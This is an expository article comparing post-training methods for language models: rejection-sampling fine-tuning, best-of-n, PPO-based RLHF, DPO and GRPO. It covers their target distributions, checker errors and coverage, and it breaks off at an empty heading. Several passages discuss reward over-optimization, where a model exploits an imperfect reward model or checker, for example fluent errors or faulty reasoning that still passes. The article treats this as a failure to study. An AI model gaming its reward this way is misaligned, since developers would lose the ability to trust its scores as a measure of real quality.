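# Fine-Tuning on the Best of Several Sampled Answers Compared with Training on Preference Rankings

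## Two ways to train on sampled answers

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, a phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses answers the model itself wrote. The developer gives the model a prompt, collects several answers, gets a judgment of which are better, and adjusts the model accordingly.

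Two ways of making that adjustment are in wide use. In one, the developer keeps only the best answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In the other, people compare whole answers and the developer trains the model on those comparisons, so the rejected answers also affect the result. The second approach includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT. It is hard to say which approach leads to fewer errors, needs less human labour, or leaves more variety in the answers, partly because the procedures overlap far more than you would expect from their names.

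Both are easier to follow if one thinks of a language model as a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. It builds up this probability one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word):

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

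Software produces an answer by drawing a token at random from the distribution, appending it to the prompt, drawing the next token, and so on. The same prompt therefore gives different answers on different tries, and a setting called temperature controls how much they differ. If a model solves an arithmetic problem on three tries out of ten, the right answer is already in the distribution, and training aims to make it more common.

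### Supervised fine-tuning

The plainest way to shift the distribution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone supplies prompts with target answers, and training raises the probability of each target, token by token. Formally, the computer minimizes a loss, a number that shrinks as the fit improves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, not the prompt, so the model learns to reply rather than to predict what users ask. Lambert (2026) gives an example of the effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When asked for the capital of France, a model trained only on web text may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. After SFT, it answers "Paris".

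People can write the target answers. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first had contractors write answers to about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The SFT loss treats every token of a target answer as equally right. If an answer contains one false sentence and nine true ones, training makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest. The loss also has no term for making a bad answer less likely.

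### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Human writers are expensive, and the model can write its own targets if something sorts the good ones from the bad. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this in five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, commonly the ones from the earlier SFT stage.
2. Draw $N$ answers to each prompt from the model. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more, at temperatures between about 0.7 and 1.0.
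3. Score every answer.
4. Select the answers to keep.
5. Run ordinary SFT on the kept answers.

Developers can do step 4 in more than one sensible way. In a worked example from Lambert, five prompts have four answers each, which gives a matrix of 20 scores, and the developer wants to keep five answers.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Kept if choosing the best per prompt | Kept if choosing the top five overall |
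|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Choosing the best answer for each prompt keeps every prompt in the training data, even where the best answer is mediocre. Choosing the best answers overall gives a higher average score (0.78 against 0.76 here) but drops prompt 5 and uses prompt 3 twice. On a real dataset, a model trained on the best answers overall trains mostly on what it already does well.

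Something similar happens when answers are scored only as right or wrong and the developer keeps all the right ones. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) had a model with four billion parameters attempt 100 counting puzzles 192 times each. Thirty-four of the puzzles were hard, meaning the model had solved them at most once in eight earlier tries. The filter kept 7,961 correct answers, only 595 of them from hard puzzles. Five puzzles contributed nothing because none of their 192 answers was correct.

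One remedy is to cap the number of answers kept per prompt. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models that judge computer code, training on every correct answer gave a score of 51.2, and training on at most five per prompt gave 67.2. The selection rule can make a large difference, and many papers do not describe it. A finding that rejection sampling did poorly is therefore weak evidence unless the rule is given.

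### Preference training

Preference training also starts from sampled answers, usually from a model that has already gone through SFT. In the classic pipeline, people compare answers, a second model is fitted to their comparisons, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so reading one set of answers yields many comparisons.

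To turn comparisons into a score, they trained a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between the number and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

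Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.

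This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt but have no firm meaning across prompts. This is a reason to be wary of the "top overall" rule in the table above when the scores come from such a reward model, since that rule compares scores across prompts, while the human labelers compared only answers to the same prompt.

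Now the language model can practise against the reward model without further human reading. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts for this, with no labels at all. The objective is to get a high score while staying close to the starting point:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model comes to favour answers that the reference model would rarely have given. The number $\beta$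 controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates at every token how much reward to expect from there on. PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome is better than the estimate and less likely if it is worse. PPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction, that token stops contributing until the next batch. This keeps one lucky or unlucky sample from damaging the model.

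The KL penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons of a limited kind of answer, and its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a 2020 experiment that varied the strength of the penalty for a model summarizing Reddit posts and asked people to judge the results. As the model earned more reward, the quality of its summaries rose at first and eventually fell. After too much optimization, the summary of a young man's question about taking up gymnastics was a misspelt rant about postponing hobbies. Researchers use the term over-optimization for raising an imperfect reward model's score past the point where true quality starts to drop. This can also happen without PPO, when a developer draws a huge number of answers and keeps only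 the one with the highest score.

### DPO and GRPO

PPO requires several large networks in memory and has a reputation for being hard to tune. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one can reach the same objective without a separate reward model and without the sampling loop. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that maximizes the penalized objective above takes each answer's old probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

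$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Let $s(y)$ be an answer's shift: the logarithm of its probability under the trained model, minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ comes from the rescaling. That last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences. So it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

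$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The term $s(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the winner has become since training began, and $s(y_l)$ measures the same for the loser. Their difference, scaled by $\beta$, acts as a score margin between the two answers. The function $-\log\sigma$ turns that margin into a loss, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and flattens out once the ranking is clearly right. Each training step therefore pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder on pairs the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

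The loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely. At the start both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss drops to 0.626. It drops to the same value if the winner's probability halves and the loser's falls to an eighth of its starting value. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often go down. The lost probability has to go to answers that nobody compared, and it is not well understood what those are.

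Instead of the value model that PPO uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the rewards of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A group has no effect if all its rewards are equal.

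### Judge, criterion and use

The textbook forms of the two methods differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between them is hard to interpret without separating those differences.

A person, a reward model or a checker has to judge the sampled answers. A person is slow and costs money for every answer. A reward model costs money once, when people label its training data, and can then score as many answers as the developer likes. A checker is a procedure that marks an answer right or wrong, such as a unit test for a program or a comparison with a known result in mathematics. It costs little to run and can check any number of answers, but it is possible only where someone can specify in advance what counts as right.

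The judge also needs a criterion, which can be holistic or specific. A holistic preference is a single overall verdict on which complete answer is better, and the InstructGPT rankings were of this kind. For evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and also answer yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, such as whether the answer made something up or ignored a constraint in the instruction. A holistic verdict combines whatever sways the judge. In OpenAI's summarization work, people tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models' summaries drifted to the maximum length. Instructions also affect how judges weigh different qualities. The InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

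The weakness of specific criteria is that they are narrow. The checker in Chaudhry's puzzles reads only the integer at the end of the answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right integer passes.

Training methods also differ in how they use the judgment. They can copy the winners, as SFT on selected answers does, or contrast winners with losers, as PPO, DPO and GRPO do. Suppose a prompt has eight sampled answers, two of them correct. Copying trains on the two and ignores the other six. GRPO gives the two correct answers an advantage of about +1.7 each and the six wrong ones about −0.6 each. On an easier prompt with seven correct answers, copying adds seven targets that the model hardly needs. GRPO gives those seven about +0.4 each and the single mistake about −2.6, so the mistake counts as much as the seven successes together. If all eight are correct, GRPO gives every answer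 an advantage of zero and so does nothing, while copying trains on all eight. Copying lowers the probability of other answers indirectly, since probabilities must add up to one, but it does not single out the answers that failed.

These choices combine freely:

| Procedure | Judge | Criterion | Use of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the answers that a preference-trained reward model scores highest | Reward model | Holistic | Copy winners |
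| PPO as in InstructGPT | Reward model | Holistic | Contrast |
| DPO on human comparisons | People | Holistic | Contrast |
| SFT on the answers that pass a test | Checker | Correctness | Copy winners |
| GRPO with the same test | Checker | Correctness | Contrast |

People tend to overlook the top row. Rejection sampling does not require a checker. In Lambert's standard description, the scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences, which can be the same model that PPO would maximize. If it is, the labels, their cost and their biases are identical, so any difference in outcome has to come from the training step. By contrast, a study that compares the fourth row with the second changes the judge, the criterion and the use of the judgments all at once, so the checker alone may account for any drop in errors.

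A single method can combine selection and contrast. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew 64 candidate answers per prompt and used a reward model to narrow them to eight. They used the same model to label the winner and loser in pairs of the remaining answers, then trained on both with DPO-type losses.

The methods in an experiment can also easily differ in how recently their answers were sampled, and one may do better simply because its training data match the current model's outputs. In Chaudhry's main comparison, rejection sampling drew all its answers once, from the untrained model, while GRPO drew new ones from the current model at each of 300 steps. DPO in its original form uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers written by another model.

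### What the names refer to

The field uses its terms loosely. "Rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it is a way to draw from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target. For language models, Liu and colleagues show that the rule is to accept an answer with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates still available. For prompt 3 in the matrix above, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the answer that scores 0.9 is always accepted, and the answers that score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 are accepted 67%, 37% and 30% of the time.

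In work on language models, "rejection sampling" generally means keeping the highest-scoring answer, or the top few, and discarding the rest. This is cruder than the statistical method, and Liu and colleagues prove that it is the limit of that method as $\beta$ goes to zero. They object that it relies entirely on the reward model and does nothing to keep the result near the original distribution. This objection is strong when a noisy reward model scores the answers and much weaker when a reliable checker does.

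The same procedure is also called RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, treat RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the same method, and keep the highest-scoring answers to each prompt. According to *Aletheia*, the original version kept the highest-scoring pairs of prompt and answer across a whole batch. The name RAFT therefore covers both columns of the matrix example.

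Expert iteration repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning in rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. Several published methods are variants of it, including STaR. According to Xiong and colleagues, STaR restarts training from the original pretrained model each round, generates one answer per problem, and on difficult problems shows the model the correct result and asks for reasoning that leads to it.

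The term "RLHF" is also used loosely. Many writers use it to mean PPO with a reward model, but Lambert counts rejection sampling as the most basic RLHF technique. A claim that RLHF beats rejection sampling makes sense only under the narrower meaning.

Best-of-$n$ also samples and scores answers, but it doesn't train the model on them. When a user asks a question, the system draws $n$ answers, scores them, and returns the top one, so every question takes $n$ answers' worth of computing. Fine-tuning on the selected answers does this extra computing once, during training, and aims to make a single answer from the new model about as good as the best of $n$ from the old one.

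## What the mathematics predicts about errors and coverage

Each method of training on sampled answers has a target distribution, which is the distribution over answers that the model would reach if training worked perfectly. Researchers can derive and compare these targets before running any experiment if they assume that training reproduces each target exactly and that nothing the model learns on one prompt carries over to another. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the first is less accurate for some methods than for others.

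One example can illustrate all the methods. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B. The model gives A 20% of the time, B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 70%.

### What each method aims at

Take first a developer who has a perfect checker and keeps every correct answer. SFT on those answers aims at the original distribution conditioned on correctness:

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p} \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

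Here $p$ is the pass rate, the total probability of all correct answers. In the example $p$ is 0.3, so A rises to 67% and B to 33%. The errors disappear and A stays twice as common as B. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any distribution without errors. That divergence is $-\log p$, or 1.20 in the example.

Best-of-$n$ needs a score rather than a verdict. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random answer from the original model scores no higher than $y$. The chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^n$. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, differentiating gives the distribution of the winner:

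$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\; n\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

With $n = 4$, an answer at the top of the range becomes four times as likely, a median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile has almost no chance of appearing. Only answers above the 63rd percentile become more likely. A fresh answer from the original model beats the best of $n$ only if it is the highest of $n+1$ independent draws, which happens one time in $n+1$. Best-of-$n$ therefore has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ against the original model, or 80% for $n = 4$.

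Real models often produce the same answer more than once, so scores tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that the best of $n$ draws has the same score as answer $y$. It is $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose a model produces answer A 20% of the time, answer B 10% and errors 70%, and a scorer ranks A above B and B above every error. Four draws are all wrong with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%, and contain no A with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. Best-of-4 therefore selects B 17% of the time and A 59%. The paper also proves that the win rate against a single draw is at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for four draws. In this example it is 74%, counting a tie as half a win.

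The target of preference training with a KL penalty is the original distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for an error, the multipliers before rescaling are about 55, 7.4 and 1.

| Target | A | B | Errors | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0 |
| Perfect filter | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.20 |
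| Best-of-4 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 0.47 |
| Best-of-4, two rounds | 97% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.48 |
| Exponential tilt, $\beta = 0.5$ | 88% | 6% | 6% | 1.14 |

B keeps a larger share under filtering than under preference training in this table because the two methods used different scoring criteria. If both good answers receive a reward of 2, the tilt yields A 64%, B 32% and errors 4%. Best-of-4 with the same scores, and ties broken at random, yields 51%, 25% and 24%. A remains twice as common as B in both. The loss of B therefore comes from the graded criterion, and the arithmetic gives no reason to attribute it to preference training as such.

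The tilted target depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, whereas best-of-$n$ depends only on their order. If B's reward rises from 1 to 1.9, the tilted target changes to A 68%, B 28% and errors 4%. The best-of-4 distribution does not change, because the ranking is the same.

### The KL formula for best-of-n

Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model, because they think a method should improve reward with as little drift as possible. For best-of-$n$, they commonly compute the drift as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This follows from the continuous formula, where the logarithm of the probability ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log F(y)$, and $\log F$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner of $n$ draws.

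The derivation fails when the same answer can be drawn twice, because a repeated draw adds no new option to choose from. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-$n$ can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps growing. They prove that the formula is an upper bound for every $n$, and show that it exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no single answer has a probability above $\delta$.

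The bound is therefore close to exact for a long essay, where any particular text is very improbable. It can be far off for one-word answers, and also for long answers if a checker marks them only right or wrong and the selector breaks ties at random. In the example above, the formula gives 0.64 for best-of-4, but the true value is 0.47. Beirami and colleagues list six earlier papers that treated the formula as an equality, including OpenAI's summarization paper. This mistake overstates the drift, which makes best-of-$n$ look worse than it is. They also cite three studies, only one of them among those six, in which best-of-$n$ still achieved at least as good a tradeoff between win rate and drift as reinforcement learning.

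### Best-of-n as a kind of preference training

The best-of-$n$ target is an exponential tilt. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that the best-of-$n$ distribution is exactly the optimum of the penalized objective when the reward is $\log F(y)$, plus a small correction for ties, and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. Choosing $n therefore sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the starting model. Because of the logarithm, this implicit reward penalizes bad answers more than it favours excellent ones. A drop from the 10th percentile to the 1st lowers the reward as much as a drop from the top to the 10th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a reward based only on ranks is harder to exploit than a raw score.

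The two targets differ under an ordinary reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) builds on the KL bound to derive how far apart they are per sequence step as sequences grow long.

SFT on the winners is the simplest way to train a model to imitate best-of-$n$. Sessa and colleagues point out that its loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ target from the model, often called the forward KL. The forward KL penalizes a model heavily for missing answers that the target contains, so a model that cannot match the target tends to spread its probability too widely. The backward KL penalizes the model for giving answers that the target lacks, so the model tends to concentrate on a few answers. BOND combines the two. On a news summarization task with $n = 8$, SFT-style training alone produced clearly lower reward ranks than either the combination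 or the backward KL alone.

Several other methods also train a model to match the best-of-$n$ distribution. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses the backward KL alone, and the method came closest to best-of-$n$ in the paper's tests on controlled generation and summarization. BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues, 2024) trains on the worst of the $n$ answers as well as the best, so the model also learns from the contrast between them.

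Sampling with a large $n$ takes a lot of computing, so BOND works in rounds. Best-of-$n$ applied to a best-of-$n$ model is the same as best-of-$n^2$ on the original, so many rounds with $n = 2$ match a single round with a very large $n$. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that such rounds converge to a distribution that no other distribution beats more than half the time. With a fixed scorer, that means all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer. In the example, a third round would leave B, a good answer, with less than one chance in a million. Mixing some of the original model back in at each round stops the process earlier, at a compromise between a high win rate and staying close to the original. The paper's method, WIND, is designed to reach a slightly different equilibrium, which is near this one when the penalty is weak and takes less computing to find.

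The predictions above describe the targets of training. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) tested how well training reaches them, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a second model whose judgments were treated as ground truth. On one dataset, they compared each method's predicted win rate with its observed win rate. SFT on preferred answers came close to its prediction. PPO fell well short, and replacing its learned reward model with the true judge did not help. Across 72 versions of the penalized objective, win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, and how well training lowered the loss predicted them better than any choice about the objective. The exponential tilt may therefore be the more ambitious target and still produce less improvement in practice, which is a reason to discount the table's last row somewhat.

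### What happens when the judge is wrong

Suppose a checker passes a share $t$ of the correct answers (its true-positive rate) and a share $f$ of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). The correct share of the answers that the developer keeps is then

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this comes to 79% when the pass rate is 0.3 and 32% when it is 0.05. The checker is equally good in both cases, but the harder prompt produces 19 wrong answers for every right one, so the checker accepts on average 1.9 wrong answers for every 0.9 right ones.

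The filter multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $t/f$, which is nine here. False positives are therefore the main concern. Halving them would raise the 32% to 49%, while a checker that never rejected a correct answer would raise it only to 34%.

Whether a second round removes wrong answers that passed the first depends on why the checker errs. If its mistakes were random, a second round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by nine again, raising the correct share from 79% to 97%. But most checkers make systematic mistakes. For example, an answer that reaches the right integer by bad reasoning passes every time. After one round the model produces only answers that pass, so a second filter removes nothing and the correct share stays at 79% however often the developer repeats the procedure.

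Noisy comparisons dilute the signal in a similar way. For SFT on the preferred answer of each pair, Zhang and Ranganath derive a win rate over the original model of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\text{Var}(w)$$

where $w$ is an answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer from the same model. If people like all the model's answers equally, the variance is zero and there is nothing to gain. If a judge always picks the better answer and there are no ties, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%, in agreement with $n/(n+1)$ for $n = 2$. Let the judge pick the worse answer a fifth of the time and the true win rate falls to 60%.

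Selecting only the top-scoring answer carries another risk, which grows with the size of the pool. Suppose the 70% of answers that are wrong in the example include some fluent errors that the scorer ranks above A, and that these errors make up 1% of all answers.

| Answers drawn | Fluent errors among winners | All errors among winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70% |
| 4 | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
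| 16 | 15% | 15% |
| 256 | 92% | 92% |

Errors fall until $n$ reaches 10 and then climb past where they started. This is a small example of over-optimization, the same rise and fall in quality that OpenAI measured in its summaries. The tilt is also vulnerable to over-optimization. If the fluent errors earn a reward of 3, they make up 25% of the target at $\beta = 0.5$, and their share approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero. A developer who instead kept every answer scoring at least as high as B would have 3% errors, whether the pool held ten answers or ten thousand.

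### When best-of-n is optimal

Two recent papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about best-of-$n$. Both study selection at inference time, but their results also apply to fine-tuning on the selected answers, to the extent that the trained model reproduces the best-of-$n$ distribution.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close any selection rule can get to a better model, given only samples from the base model and an imperfect reward model. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. Coverage, $C$, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better model's answers. No rule can guarantee an average shortfall in true reward below roughly $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Even with the ideal $n$, best-of-$n$ guarantees only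 a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and they construct cases in which it does no better. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.046, nearly five times as large as $\varepsilon$.

$n$ must be large enough for a good answer to turn up, but small enough to keep out the rare answers that the reward model overrates. These requirements conflict less when the better model never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times likelier than the base model does. Under this condition, which Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage, a well-tuned best-of-$n$ matches the theoretical limit up to a logarithmic factor. They expect uniform coverage to be a much stricter condition than average coverage.

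*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by win rate instead of average reward, and the judge's error by how often it is wrong about which of two answers is better. By these measures, a well-tuned best-of-$n$ is optimal, again up to a logarithmic factor. This does not contradict the 2025 result, because the hard cases there rely on rare answers with very high true reward, which shift an average a good deal but hardly affect a win rate.

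It is debatable whether win rate or average reward is the better measure for open-ended writing. Sriraman and Block argue for win rate because nobody observes a numerical true reward, only choices between answers. The dispute does not matter for error rates, because when an answer is simply right or wrong, average reward equals accuracy, and a well-tuned best-of-$n$ is optimal in both papers. Theory therefore gives no reason to think that selecting winners must leave more errors than a cleverer use of the same scores. In practice, tuning is difficult because the best $n$ depends on the judge's error and on the prompt, and a developer knows neither exactly.

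Both papers offer a rule that does not get worse as the pool grows. Huang and colleagues use a form of statistical rejection sampling in which the acceptance probability is zero below a cutoff and rises in proportion to the score above it. Sriraman and Block use a simpler rule, which picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the pool. They show that its target is the original distribution conditioned on scoring above a threshold. This is the perfect filter's formula with a score cutoff in place of correctness, and the same rule fixed the problem in the example with the blind spot. A developer can apply it in training without new machinery, for example by drawing 64 answers and running SFT on the best 16 instead of the best one. $M$ still has to be chosen with care, since a cutoff set too high selects the same overrated answers.

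### Copying winners is already reinforcement learning

SFT on correct answers looks like imitation, and people often contrast it with reinforcement learning. At the level of a single training step the contrast mostly dissolves. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward $R$, and a standard identity, the policy gradient, gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

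If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers drop out of the policy gradient's average, leaving the SFT gradient on the correct answers. This equivalence requires samples from the current model, so it is exact for the first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and less accurate for later steps, until the developer samples new answers from the updated model.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, carried this further. They show that several popular algorithms all climb some increasing function of the pass rate $p$, and that they differ only in which function. If the developer averages over all samples and counts wrong ones as zero, the function is $p$ itself. If the developer averages only over the correct answers to each prompt, it is close to $\log p$. For GRPO it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The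 slope of each function is the weight that training puts on raising the pass rate of a given prompt:

| Method | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 30% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each prompt counts equally | 20 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

These are idealized values for large samples. With eight draws per prompt, the 20 in the second row falls to 6.7, because two times in three none of the eight answers is correct and the developer has to skip the prompt.

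Keeping every correct answer corresponds to the first row, and the kept data come mostly from easy prompts, as in Chaudhry's puzzles. Capping the number of answers per prompt moves training toward the second row. The cap that improved the *Aletheia* judges so much therefore changed the training objective as well as the data.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one function over another. A model flexible enough to maximize any of them would always give a correct answer. The functions depend only on the total probability of being right, not on which correct answer the model gives, so a model that always gives A scores as well as one that still gives B a third of the time.

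In expectation, losing answers add little. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own answers. Rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones therefore give exactly twice the expected gradient of rewards of 1 and 0. Training the model to make wrong answers less likely has the same average effect as training it to make right ones more likely, provided the answers are sampled from the current model.

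The methods differ in the noise around that average. If the model already answers a prompt correctly every time, the expected gradient is zero, but copying still raises the probability of the correct answers sampled in each batch. Over many batches, chance alone can make the model stop producing the other correct answers. GRPO makes no update on such a prompt. This loss of variety under copying fits Xiong and colleagues' observation that training only on winners quickly reduced the model's randomness, which hampered later exploration.

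Training on losing answers can do harm when a prompt has no winning ones. If all eight samples are wrong and each has a reward of −1, training lowers the probability of all eight without indicating which answers should become more likely. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over the simpler ±1 method to ignoring these prompts. They also suggest that judging an answer only by its final result may be too coarse for unlearning, since a wrong answer can contain many sound steps.

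### How DPO can lose the preferred answer

DPO also targets the exponential tilt, but only if the data include many judgments of the same pairs and judges disagree at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In the running example, people would have to prefer A to an error 88% of the time. A typical dataset has one label per pair, so the observed rate is 100%, and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite.

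Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, worked out when the DPO loss reaches its minimum for a flexible model and a dataset in which every answer appears only once. The loss is minimized whenever the losers' probability goes to zero and the winners keep any positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to answers outside the dataset. Suppose the errors in the example are of two kinds, 35% each, and the only comparisons set A against the first kind. A model that gives A 1% of the time and the second kind of error 99% of the time has a DPO loss near zero, even though its error rate has risen from 70% to 99%. According to Fisch and colleagues, raising $\beta$ can only slow the approach to such an outcome.

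Zhang and Ranganath describe the same weakness in terms of win rate, which can fall while the DPO loss improves. They therefore advise using win rate, not loss, to decide when to stop training. SFT on winners cannot fail in this way, because its loss rises whenever the winners as a group become less likely. PPO and GRPO have a different safeguard. If probability shifts toward the second kind of error, the model starts to produce such errors, and the judge can then give them low scores.

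According to Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the known guarantees for plain DPO require comparisons covering everything the model might learn to do, including its worst options. For cautious variants, data covering one good policy is enough. One such variant adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which suggests that imitating good answers and learning from comparisons work better together than their usual framing as rivals implies. Barla and colleagues' own method trains several DPO models on separate slices of the data and rates each answer by the lowest score it gets from any of them.

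### Answers missing from the pool

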